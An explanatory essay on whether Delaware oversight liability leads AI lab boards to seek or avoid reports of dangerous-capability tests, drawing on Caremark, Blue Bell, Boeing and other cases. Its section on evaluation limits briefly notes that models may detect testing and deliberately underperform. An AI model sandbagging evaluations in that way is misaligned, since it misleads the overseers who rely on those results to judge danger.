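# Does director oversight liability push AI lab boards to seek or to avoid knowledge of dangerous capabilities?

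## What do directors owe, and what is a dangerous-capability evaluation?

Director oversight liability is the personal liability that company directors can face when they make no effort to watch for lawbreaking or ignore signs of it. Its leading rules come from the courts of Delaware, the legal home of several large AI developers. These rules matter to a choice that the board of such a developer, or "AI lab", may face before a major release. The board can commission a test of whether the next model helps novices build a biological weapon and ask to see the result itself, or it can leave the matter to management.

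It would be normal for a board to leave this to management. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do, and in a large company it mostly directs. It hires and fires the chief executive, sets strategy and approves the biggest transactions, often through small committees. For nearly everything else, it depends on what managers tell it. Section 141 fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care.

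### Who can sue a director, and for what

Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them. According to *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, courts intervene only over gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Courts also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that protects decisions directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if they turn out badly.

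The duty of loyalty is stricter. It forbids directors to enrich themselves at the company's expense and requires them to act in good faith. A director who has the company break the law to make money violates this duty even if the company profits.

Stockholders usually enforce these duties through a derivative suit. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* explains that a stockholder brings such a suit on the company's behalf to enforce the company's rights. The suit therefore concerns the company's own losses, such as a fine or a settlement, and any damages go to the company. Someone injured by a weapon would have to sue under some other body of law.

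The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A stockholder must first ask the directors to sue, or show with specific facts that asking would be pointless because they could not judge the matter impartially. One way is to show that the directors themselves face a substantial likelihood of liability. Much of the litigation over oversight therefore takes place at the start of a case, over whether the complaint contains enough facts to go forward.

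Carelessness alone almost never costs a director money. *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (Pollman, 2019) traces this to *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a board had been grossly negligent in making a corporate decision. Corporate America protested, and the legislature quickly passed section 102(b)(7), which allows a company's charter to include an exculpation clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Almost every company that could adopt such a clause did.

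Under the current text of the *General Corporation Law*, the clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts "not in good faith", knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. The remaining risk for a director who has taken nothing from the company is a finding of bad faith, meaning that the director knew of a duty and disregarded it.

Officers have less protection from liability than directors. In a 2023 ruling on a McDonald's executive (available on Justia), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. Section 102(b)(7) does not allow a charter to exculpate them in derivative suits. A board that leaves the weapons test to management is therefore relying on people who have their own legal reasons to worry about the result.

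### How the oversight duty grew

For three decades, Delaware directors could know very little without risking liability. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court heard a case about a maker of electrical equipment with more than 31,000 employees, some of whom had conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids. The company and four employees pleaded guilty. The directors left the pricing of specific products to the departments. They first learned of the problem in 1959, from newspaper stories about a proposed investigation of identical bids.

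The stockholders argued that the board should have had a system for detecting wrongdoing. They pointed to two federal decrees from 1937 that had barred the company from this sort of price-fixing. Only three of the directors knew of the decrees, and all three had satisfied themselves that the company had done nothing wrong. The court held that directors may trust their subordinates until something arouses suspicion, and until then need not run "a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing". It added that a director who ignored obvious danger signs would be liable. A board therefore had little legal reason to look for wrongdoing, since directors risked liability only for danger signs they saw or should have seen.

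The Court of Chancery changed this in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors charged it with paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors, both sides agreed to settle, and Chancellor William Allen only had to decide whether the settlement was fair. In his opinion, he also interpreted *Allis-Chalmers* as letting boards assume their employees are honest, but not as letting them go without any system for finding out what was going on.

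Allen reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without relevant and timely information. He added that federal sentencing guidelines had begun to reward companies for detecting and reporting their own violations, and that no director acting in good faith could overlook this incentive. He concluded that directors had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had an adequate information and reporting system. The level of detail was a matter of business judgment, and no system would catch everything.

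Allen set a very high bar for liability. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reporting system, would show the lack of good faith needed for liability. He called the stockholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and thought this difficulty was good because capable people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards. In Caremark itself, the case that gave oversight claims their name, the directors had taken legal advice, received an auditor's report and tightened company policies, and Allen found the claims against them extremely weak.

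Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, so an exculpation clause in a company's charter could eliminate damages for careless oversight. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court approved the *Caremark* standard but placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, and a charter cannot exculpate disloyalty. The court reasoned that directors who consciously disregard their oversight responsibilities act in bad faith, and that a director who acts in bad faith is disloyal.

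*Stone* shows how little a board may need to do. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, some of them connected to a fraud against more than forty investors. A federal agency had found that the bank's anti-money-laundering program "lacked adequate board and management oversight". But AmSouth had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the program each quarter. The Delaware Supreme Court considered this a reasonable system and rejected the suit, refusing to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". On this reasoning, a lab's board that received regular briefings on the company's testing would be hard to sue, even if the tests had missed a very dangerous capability.

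Since *Stone*, a Caremark claim, meaning a claim that directors breached the oversight duty, has come in two main forms:

- An **information-systems claim** alleges that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up monitoring of a central risk and reporting on it to the board.
- A **red-flags claim** alleges that the directors knew of clear warning signs and consciously did nothing adequate about them.

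Both kinds of claim require proof that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. In an information-systems claim, the directors need not have known of the danger, as long as they knew they had made no attempt to find out about it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors who, according to WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019), had no board committee for food safety. Directors seldom write down that they are neglecting their duties, so courts infer their state of mind from what they did and what they were in a position to see.

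### What the test can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could do or enable severe harm. Developers commonly test whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and do AI research or other long tasks without supervision. For weapons, they measure "uplift", which is how much the model helps someone who already has textbooks and a search engine.

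The cheapest tests are sets of questions, for example on why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Other tests give the model tools and a task to finish, or pay specialists to spend days trying to get dangerous help out of it. The most direct method is a controlled trial. One group of novices works on a stand-in for part of a weapons project with the model's help, a second group has only the internet, and experts grade both. If 40% of the first group succeed and 15% of the second, the uplift is 25 percentage points. (These figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

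The developer's staff do most of the evaluation work, often on a version of the model that has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Contractors, independent evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also do some of it, generally with access the developer grants.

A developer's response to a worrying result depends largely on its frontier safety framework, a published document describing which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typical responses are tighter security against theft of the model, filters that block dangerous conversations, and a restricted or delayed release. Some frameworks also give the board a role in these decisions. A developer may add safeguards because it can no longer rule out the danger, even if it hasn't proved that the model is dangerous.

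Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since superseded, is an example of how developers report such findings. A system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which are designed for models that might substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that the model did not need the next level of safeguards. One question behind that conclusion was whether the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Most of the automated tests for this were no longer informative because the model scored too well on them, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff.

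A negative result is weak evidence of safety. Testers may not have found the best way to use the model, and outsiders who have more time or better tools, or who train the model further, may get more out of it after release. The tasks are stand-ins for dangerous work, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and a model might deliberately do badly.

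Small samples also can't rule out success rates that would be worrying for a weapon that could kill thousands. If thirty novices try a task with the model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A positive result is also imperfect evidence of danger, because a model can answer hard questions about virology without being able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, much of which depends on manual skill. A board is therefore more likely to receive a graded judgment with caveats than a yes or no. Section 141 still protects directors from liability if the report turns out to be mistaken, provided they chose competent testers and relied on the report in good faith.

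### Back to the board's choice

A central compliance risk is a legal risk so important to the company that its board must be informed of it. If a court would treat a model's ability to help with weapons as such a risk, the information-systems claim gives directors a reason to ask for a test of that ability. A standing order for evaluations, with regular reports to a board committee, is the kind of evidence that defeated the suit in *Stone*. A board that relied on whatever management chose to report would have a weaker defense. Shapira (2025) argues in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that directors who delegate oversight of the company's most critical risks and uncritically accept what they are told are probably not trying in good faith to oversee.

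The red-flags claim, by contrast, gives directors a reason to avoid knowledge. Once they have read that the model gives novices real help, they can no longer say they did not know, and they must respond, perhaps by delaying a release worth a great deal of money. If a stockholder later sues over their response, the same report that protects the board against a charge of not looking can be used to show what the directors knew and when. Had the report never reached them, that evidence would not exist. Shapira writes that directors have strong incentives to remain ignorant of decisions that put profit ahead of everything else, and sees the information-systems claim as the law's main answer to those incentives.

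## Can directors be liable for a danger they never heard about?

Directors can be liable for a danger they never heard about if they made no attempt to learn of it. In an information-systems claim, the judge considers whether the risk was central to the company, whether the board had any system for learning about it, and whether the directors made a genuine effort to use that system. Judges routinely dismissed such claims for more than twenty years after *Caremark*, until a case involving an ice cream company changed that.

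### The silent minutes at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, is one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 listeria, a foodborne bacterium, spread from its plants into its products. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three of them died. Blue Bell recalled everything it made, stopped production and laid off over a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted its existing stockholders, one of whom sued. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) of the Delaware Supreme Court took these facts from the stockholder's complaint and the company's own documents. He assumed that the complaint was accurate, as judges must at this early stage of a lawsuit.

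Management had years of warning. In July 2009 inspectors from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant. They came back the next May, cited ten violations, including another drip, and noticed a spider near the ingredients. State inspectors in Alabama kept ordering cleaning and repairs. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Strine compared what management knew with what the board's minutes recorded:

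| Board meeting | What management knew | What the minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2014 | An outside laboratory had reported listeria twice in nine days | Nothing about listeria |
| April 29, 2014 | More positive listeria tests that month, and three tests for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state environmental regulator |
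| September 30, 2014 | Repeated positive listeria tests during the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | A limited recall had started two days earlier | The FDA was working with Texas inspectors on the recall |
| March 25, 2015 | Health officials suspected a link to illnesses in Kansas, and the recall had grown | A resolution supporting the chief executive, management and employees |

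The remark about the audit was the board's only discussion of food safety before the recall.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, it hired an outside laboratory, the government inspected its plants, and its executives regularly briefed the board on operations. The trial judge, Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights, concluded that the stockholder was really complaining about how well the monitoring had worked, and *Caremark* does not make directors liable for that.

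The Supreme Court reversed. In Strine's view, the manual and the inspections showed only that management was following routine rules, which are not usually directed at the board. The briefings on operations did not help the directors either. Managers touch on operations at almost every company board meeting, so if such briefings were enough, no board could fail the test.

In outline, he reasoned that because Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream, the safety of its ice cream was the most obvious thing for its board to monitor. A board trying to monitor it would leave evidence, such as a committee, a regular agenda item, or a rule that management must pass on important safety reports. The stockholder had obtained the company's records and found none of these. The board had also received some good news about safety but none of the bad. A court could therefore infer that the directors had made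 no effort to be informed about a critical risk, and making no such effort is bad faith.

One objection is that directors may fail to ask about food safety out of complacency or trust in a family that has run the company since 1919. That sounds like carelessness, for which an exculpation clause would protect them. The opinion addresses this objection mainly through the importance of the risk. It is hard to believe that the whole board of an ice cream company never thought about food safety.

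The inference was also provisional, because judges must draw reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favor before trial. The ruling entitled this stockholder only to gather more evidence. Shapira notes that, when he wrote, none of the successful Caremark cases he discusses had ended in a stockholder win at trial. They were successful in that judges refused to dismiss them.

### Which risks are central?

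Few companies have a risk as obvious as Blue Bell's. A large company faces far more legal risks than its directors can follow, and judges let boards delegate most of them. Shapira uses the cases since 2019 to identify three signs that a risk is too important for the board to delegate entirely.

Some risks are self-evidently important, such as the safety of a company's only product. A company with many products can also have such risks, such as airplane safety for an airplane maker or pipeline safety for a pipeline operator. In *Clovis* (2019), the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a young biotech company whose success depended on one drug and for which compliance with the FDA's testing protocols was central. The surviving claim was that the board ignored warnings, because it did receive reports on the drug trial. Still, Shapira draws from the case the general rule that a board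 in a heavily regulated industry must put the core regulatory requirements on its agenda.

Other risks are self-disclosed, meaning the company itself has described them as important. Judges can look at its mission statement, its internal ranking of risks, or the qualities it regularly advertises. In a 2023 ruling about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the court noted that the company called itself "America's best first job" and stressed respectful workplaces in its code of conduct. The judge said he did not have to infer that harassment was a critical risk, because the company had said so.

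The remaining risks are those that would be disastrous for a company's reputation. Shapira intends this category to be small, and it mostly covers dangers that involve no clear violation of law. Judges have treated cybersecurity as critical for some companies, because customers who don't trust a company with their data will stop buying from it. Carbon emissions matter enormously to society, but they usually fall outside the category because, Shapira argues, they do limited harm to any one company's reputation.

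Some labs publicly call their own models potentially catastrophic. Such a lab sells access to a handful of similar models, so it looks more like Blue Bell than like a conglomerate, and the safety of those models is plausibly a self-evident risk. The self-disclosed sign fits even better. If someone used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a weapon, for instance, stockholders suing Anthropic's directors would surely quote the company's description of its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and could add its frontier safety framework and any mission statement about developing AI safely. A mass killing traced to a lab's model could also damage the lab's reputation and drive away customers, staff and investors all at once.

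A lab's directors could accept that the company's gravest danger is its models helping people build weapons, and still argue that this is not a legal risk and so falls outside "compliance". Blue Bell's board had failed to monitor a risk that food safety law already covered, and courts are reluctant to call a risk central when no clear illegality is involved.

A lab could try to weaken the self-disclosed sign by saying less about danger. This would probably not help much, since a judge could still find the risk self-evident from what the company sells. But it would give the directors a better argument that they are being judged in hindsight. Shapira warns judges against this, because a risk that looks central when a case is heard may not have looked central years earlier. Directors could hardly argue that nobody foresaw the harm if their company had published warnings beforehand.

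### Boards that had the paperwork

After Blue Bell, a board could be expected to set up a committee and keep minutes. The harder cases involve boards that had done at least some of this.

In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the company had persistent trouble meeting the legal requirements for financial reporting. The directors pointed out that they had an audit committee and an outside auditor. According to Shapira, the Court of Chancery called these the "trappings of oversight" and looked at what the committee had done. The committee had met only sporadically, when regulators made it necessary, and had spent far too little time on the problem, so the court let the claim proceed.

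The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed everyone on board. According to StudyBuddyPro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a brief for law students, no board committee was specifically responsible for overseeing airplane safety, and safety was not a regular agenda item. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the case go ahead. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two crashes.

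According to Shapira, Boeing's board minutes mentioned safety and management reports covered it. But the judge thought the directors spent too little time on safety, discussed it mostly as a matter of satisfying the regulator, and accepted management's information too readily. They treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem.

Other boards did little and still won. In *Horman v. Abney*, Slights (2017) ruled for the directors of the delivery company UPS, two years before the Supreme Court reversed him over Blue Bell. In 2005 UPS had settled an investigation by New York's attorney general into deliveries of untaxed cigarettes. It promised to audit its tobacco shippers and pay $1,000 for each violation, and the agreement expressly bound its directors. UPS complied at first. Then, according to the stockholders, it shipped thousands of cartons of untaxed cigarettes from 2010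 to 2014, and no board document from those years discussed compliance until regulators were already pursuing the company. The city and state of New York sued UPS in 2015 for at least $180 million.

Slights found no bad faith and dismissed the case. He did not count the 2005 agreement as a red flag, because years of compliance had given the directors reason to think the problem was solved. According to Shapira's summary, he also held that directors need not actively monitor the monitors, and that a lack of board documents about continued compliance was not enough to support a claim. That last holding is hard to reconcile with Blue Bell, at least for a risk central to the business. UPS could argue that cigarettes were not central to its business, since it delivered more than 18 million packages a day.

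A similar suit against FedEx in 2021 failed for a different reason. *Chancery extinguishes case against FedEx board for illegal cigarette shipments* (Sherry, 2021) reports that the complaint itself showed the board had kept informed about the shipments and taken steps to stop them. The case therefore leaves open whether a board that had not kept informed would have won after Blue Bell.

SolarWinds is the more important example for an AI lab. In late 2020 the software company disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. The stockholders showed that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack, although the court considered it a risk critical to the business. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Court of Chancery dismissed their claim, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the next year. The board had assigned cybersecurity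 to a committee. The trial judge agreed that the committee should have passed its concerns on to the full board, but he considered this poor oversight, not bad faith.

### Real effort or a show?

Some commentators point to the number of deaths to explain why 26 months of silence was acceptable at SolarWinds when Boeing's occasional discussions were not. Shapira answers that *Hughes* survived a motion to dismiss although nobody died, while *Hamrock* (2022), a case about potentially deadly pipeline safety failures, was dismissed. He thinks the difference may be partly that outside criminals attacked SolarWinds, whereas Boeing's problems were its own, but that this does not explain why the pipeline company's oversight was good enough and Blue Bell's was not.

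His own explanation is that judges distinguish genuine compliance programs from cosmetic ones, which look sound from outside but do little. On this reading, judges look for signs that the directors really wanted to know. The SolarWinds committee met several times, heard presentations on cybersecurity and added cybersecurity to its charter. It did not report to the board, partly because SolarWinds was becoming a public company and then the pandemic began. Boeing's directors discussed the crash, but mostly how it affected the company's image.

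This works very well for *Hughes*, where the committee existed largely for show, and it also fits Boeing. Blue Bell is a poor test because it had no board-level system to judge. UPS is harder to explain, because the directors won even though nothing in the board's documents showed a continuing effort to check on cigarettes after 2010. Shapira attributes the part of that ruling about relying on others to older, more lenient law.

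SolarWinds fits the theory if one accepts the judge's view of the facts, but another judge could have viewed them less favorably. A board that wanted to look diligent would produce just such an amended charter and a few presentations, and the committee did not share its concerns for more than two years. If the judge had called these efforts cosmetic, the theory would have explained that result just as easily. The theory describes what judges say they are looking for better than it predicts what they will find, and Shapira concedes that no single guideline determines how much oversight is enough.

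Judges also disagree somewhat about how closely to examine a board's oversight system. Strine wrote that he was not examining how effective Blue Bell's board-level system had been, only whether the directors had tried to create one. In *Hamrock*, the Court of Chancery said it had to look for some sign that a system was effective. The two approaches can be reconciled, since a system that plainly could not work suggests that the directors were not trying. But the second encourages judges to grade a board's work after a disaster, which *Caremark* was supposed to prevent. Most of the recent rulings come from the trial court, and Shapira warns that some of these trends could reverse within a few years.

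### The officers who do know

Some of a lab's executives will know the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, even if its board has never asked about them. Laster (2023) explains in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* what executives must do with such knowledge.

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company fired him in 2019. Restaurant workers filed sexual harassment complaints with a federal agency in 2016 and 2018, and in September 2018 workers from ten cities went on strike over the issue. Two months later Fairhurst pulled an employee onto his lap at a staff party, in front of more than thirty people. When stockholders sued him for ignoring the warning signs, he argued that only directors have an oversight duty.

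Laster disagreed. Officers owe the company the same duties as directors, and the reasons for requiring oversight apply to them at least as strongly. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather the information they need to run their own areas, and must deal with red flags there or report them to the chief executive and the board. Outside those areas the duty is much weaker, although an especially serious warning might require an officer to speak up. Stockholders still have to prove bad faith. In Fairhurst's case, Laster thought it reasonable to infer that a man who harassed employees himself had consciously ignored harassment by others.

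At a lab, this duty would fall most heavily on whoever runs dangerous-capability evaluations. That officer needs a way to get the results and cannot knowingly fail to act on an alarming one. The head of sales would normally have no such duty, but evidence that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon might be serious enough to create one. The easiest way for either officer to avoid liability is to tell the board, so directors who would rather not know can't count on their executives to keep quiet.

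Officers may keep quiet anyway. Blue Bell's managers had the listeria results for two years and did not pass them on to the board. The Supreme Court also revived the claim against two of those executives, after finding reason to doubt that one director, who owed his whole career to the chief executive's family, could judge them impartially. This points to a weakness in the officers' duty, because the board normally decides whether to sue an officer who kept quiet, and a board that was glad not to hear about the danger has little reason to sue.

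### How little is enough?

Suppose a lab's board gives AI safety to one committee, which hears from management once a year. Would that be enough?

This arrangement would probably be enough to defeat an information-systems claim. It is less than the yearly briefing and quarterly committee reviews that sufficed in *Stone*, but it is arguably no worse than the oversight in *SolarWinds*, where the full board heard nothing about cybersecurity for over two years. It also supplies much of what was missing at Blue Bell, which had no committee, schedule or reporting rule for food safety. A judge who followed *SolarWinds* would find that the directors had made an effort, even if a weak one.

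I would be less confident if the committee existed in name but did little. In *China Agritech* (2013), the company had an audit committee but could not produce minutes of any meeting, and the court held this against the directors. A lab's committee would also be in trouble if its minutes showed that it discussed dangerous capabilities only as a public relations issue.

The biggest weakness is that management would decide what to report. The Blue Bell board heard about one successful audit, but this did not help the directors, because nothing required management to tell them about the failures. A lab can easily fix this with a standing instruction that certain results must go to the committee, such as any test that crosses a threshold in the company's frontier safety framework. Timing may matter too. A yearly briefing makes sense for a program that changes slowly, but a lab can release several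 models between briefings, and the *Caremark* court called for timely information.

Even with these improvements, the directors might not learn much, because they decide how much detail they receive. A committee could ask for a one-page summary of whether each model stayed below the company's thresholds and never have to see how much the model helped novices, how many people took part in the trial, or which tests had stopped being informative. The summary would be a legal problem only if the directors had chosen it to avoid seeing the rest, and a stockholder would need evidence of that motive.

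## What does a board take on once it has been told of a danger?

Directors who learn of a danger must respond to it in good faith, but the response need not be quick or successful. In August 2026, in a second suit over Boeing's planes, the Court of Chancery considered whether stockholders could use detailed safety reports against a board.

### Ninety-five pages of warnings

The suit over the two 737 MAX crashes ended in a settlement that brought Boeing $237.5 million and required it to reform its board. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the company set up an Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

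On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed the four bolts that held the plug to repair some rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody inspected the work or recorded the removal. Regulators grounded 171 planes and capped production.

The stockholders who sued could hardly claim that the board had no reporting system. Instead, they filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports the directors had received over three years, and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn, who had let the first Boeing suit go ahead, dismissed this one. She warned that the stockholders' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is".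 She also explained why particular reports didn't count:

| What the board heard | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| The workforce was new and inexperienced, and suppliers' parts had defects | These were ordinary business risks |
| The Federal Aviation Administration had sent investigation letters and compliance notices | Nothing showed that the directors knew what the notices were about |
| Employees were wrongly certifying work as complete, with no meaningful improvement by 2023 | Management was looking for the causes and retraining staff |
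| Workers left debris in planes, and tool control was poor | The stockholders did not connect these problems to the missing bolts |

The ruling is good news for boards that ask for a lot of information. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) presents it as showing the value of engaged oversight. It is a trial-court decision, but according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), Zurn had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court and was sitting as a trial judge to finish the case.

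Other boards may not get the same result. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes the ruling as narrower than other recent ones, and notes that Boeing's board had spent years overhauling safety after the crashes. A lab's board that received equally detailed reports and did little in response could not point to a similar record.

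The reports still burdened the directors, who had to defend themselves for more than a year and a half before Zurn dismissed the case. A federal court in Virginia had also refused to dismiss separate claims over the board's role in allegedly misleading statements about safety oversight. A director who has read a worrying report takes a risk by approving a reassuring public statement.

### When does a report become a red flag?

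In a red-flags claim, the stockholder has to show that a warning reached the directors and made the need to act obvious. The warning must also be closely related to the harm that followed, and the directors must have consciously failed to act on it.

A board's duty to respond to a warning isn't limited to central compliance risks. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that Laster rejected that limit in the McDonald's litigation. Directors may choose to spend most of their monitoring effort on the most important risks, but they can't ignore clear evidence of lawbreaking just because it concerns a less important one.

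**How clear must a warning be?** Several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. The drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had a business that put cancer drugs into syringes without the required approval. Berman Tabacco's *AmerisourceBergen Corp. Derivative Litigation*, a page by one of the stockholders' law firms, reports a guilty plea in 2017 and more than $875 million in fines, penalties and settlements.

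The stockholders argued that the directors had received several warnings. An outside law firm had reported gaps in compliance, a former executive had filed a whistleblower suit, and federal prosecutors had sent a subpoena. A director could have explained away any one of these. BLB&G, another of the stockholders' firms, says that the problems still continued for years and that the company had left the whole syringe program out of its standard regulatory audits. In *Chou* (2020), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock let the case go ahead. According to the National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims*, he ruled that the complaint supported an inference that directors and officers had consciously disregarded various red flags.

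AmerisourceBergen's stockholders sued again over opioids in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*, after the company had agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle claims that it shipped huge quantities of the drugs without stopping suspicious orders. By then its directors had seen years of subpoenas, investigations and lawsuits by state governments. In the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2022, Laster thought these warnings would ordinarily be enough to support a claim, but he dismissed the suit because a federal judge in West Virginia had found after a trial that the company had complied with its legal duties. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in December 2023, ruling that he should not have treated the federal judge's findings as settling the matter so early in the case.

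In 2023 Laster let part of a similar suit go ahead against Walmart, whose pharmacies had filled opioid prescriptions while the company was bound by a settlement with federal drug regulators. Zurn later took part of her test for Boeing from his ruling. Under that test, the warnings must show that "the corporation was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma".

The three kinds of warning in *Chou* were enough because they were mostly accusations of illegality, many of them from outsiders, and they repeatedly concerned the same problem at AmerisourceBergen. The 95 pages of warnings in the Boeing case were not enough because they were mostly internal reports about many different problems, and they usually came with an account of what management was doing. A few complaints about one risk are therefore stronger evidence than many routine slides about different risks.

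**How close must a warning be to the harm?** In *Hamrock* (2022), stockholders sued the directors of the gas company NiSource after excess pressure in its pipes caused fires and explosions in Massachusetts. They cited earlier safety violations and reports to the board about pipeline risks. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that a red flag must be connected closely enough to the disaster to make the directors' inaction look like bad faith. Zurn relied on this passage. Reports of general risks were not enough, and could even show that the reporting system was working.

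The *Hamrock* rule would help a lab whose tests had warned of a different danger from the one that caused the loss. If the board ignored evidence that a model could help make a pathogen, and criminals then used the model to break into a bank, stockholders would have trouble linking the warning to the loss. They would have a stronger case if the board had ignored a report that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass, because that weakness could have contributed to either crime.

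In *Marchner v. Riley* (Will, 2026; the cover misprints the year as 2025), the Court of Chancery required actual knowledge of misconduct for directors to be liable. The investment firm B. Riley put hundreds of millions of dollars into a buyout of Franchise Group, a company led by a friend of B. Riley's founder. Within months, federal authorities implicated the friend in a fraud at a different firm, and B. Riley later wrote off about $490 million. A stockholder alleged that members of the audit committee "should have recognized" that the financial projections were out of date.

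That was an allegation of constructive knowledge, meaning that the law would treat the directors as knowing what they should have known. Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that this cannot show bad faith. The stockholder needed specific facts showing that the directors actually knew of misconduct and consciously failed to act. The case was also weak because the supposed red flags were signs of a poor investment, and the fraud took place at a company that B. Riley's board had no duty to monitor. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, describes the case as little more than a complaint about flawed research before a deal.

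An older line of Delaware cases seems to hold directors to a slightly stricter standard. Zurn quotes one that counts red flags if they are "visible to the careful observer", which sounds like a rule about what directors should have noticed. But she still looked for evidence of what Boeing's directors knew. They had learned that the aviation regulator was sending the company formal notices, though the stockholders could not show that the directors knew the notices concerned missing records of removed parts. A careful director might have asked what the notices were about, but failing to ask was not enough to show bad faith.

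Vague reports are legally safer for directors than precise ones because they are poor evidence of what the directors knew. A slide stating that a model raised novices' success rate from 27% to 47% is much better evidence than one that only lists biological misuse among the company's "elevated risks", even if both slides describe the same test.

### A response need not succeed

Directors have a lot of freedom in how they respond, even to a clear warning. In a second 2023 ruling in the McDonald's case, Laster considered whether the company's directors had ignored red flags about sexual harassment between 2015 and 2020. He thought the warnings were real but dismissed the claim because the board had responded. Among other things, the company had hired outside consultants, revised its policies and started new training. He held that the business judgment rule ordinarily protects a board's choice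 of how to respond to a red flag.

The board's response generally doesn't have to succeed, either. Zurn quotes a ruling about a data breach at Marriott: "An attempted yet failed remediation effort generally cannot implicate bad faith." She takes a similar view of false certifications at Boeing. In 2022 management trained employees, simplified their instructions and looked for root causes, but by 2023 the rate of violations had not fallen. Management blamed confusion among employees and increased the training. Zurn saw managers working on a difficult problem, and no sign that the board needed to step in.

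Announcing more training may not be enough to meet this duty, because courts look for pretense. Stradley's *Chancery Court Board Oversight Failures Over Alleged Workplace Sexual Misconduct* describes a case against directors of eXp, a real estate company, over allegations that agents had been drugging and raping colleagues. A whistleblower on the board had recommended reforms. According to the court's account of the allegations, the company adopted none of them and did not follow its outside lawyers' advice. The court held that a response does not protect directors if it was plausibly "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging", and accompanied by an effort to conceal the problem.

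The eXp allegations are extreme and very different from Boeing's failed training program. A board that responds half-heartedly but not dishonestly would probably avoid liability, so the law may do little to make a board's response effective.

Directors cannot respond to a warning by knowingly breaking the law, however carefully they weigh the decision. In *Massey* (2011), stockholders accused a coal company's leaders of knowingly violating mine safety law to save money, and the Court of Chancery thought it reasonable to infer bad faith. Boeing's stockholders applied this theory to the company's "aggressive production schedules", but Zurn rejected it because they had not claimed that the production targets themselves were illegal. Management had also changed the targets when problems came up. For example, it postponed the deadline for 737 MAX production to reach 38 planes per month from the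 end of 2022 to mid-2023.

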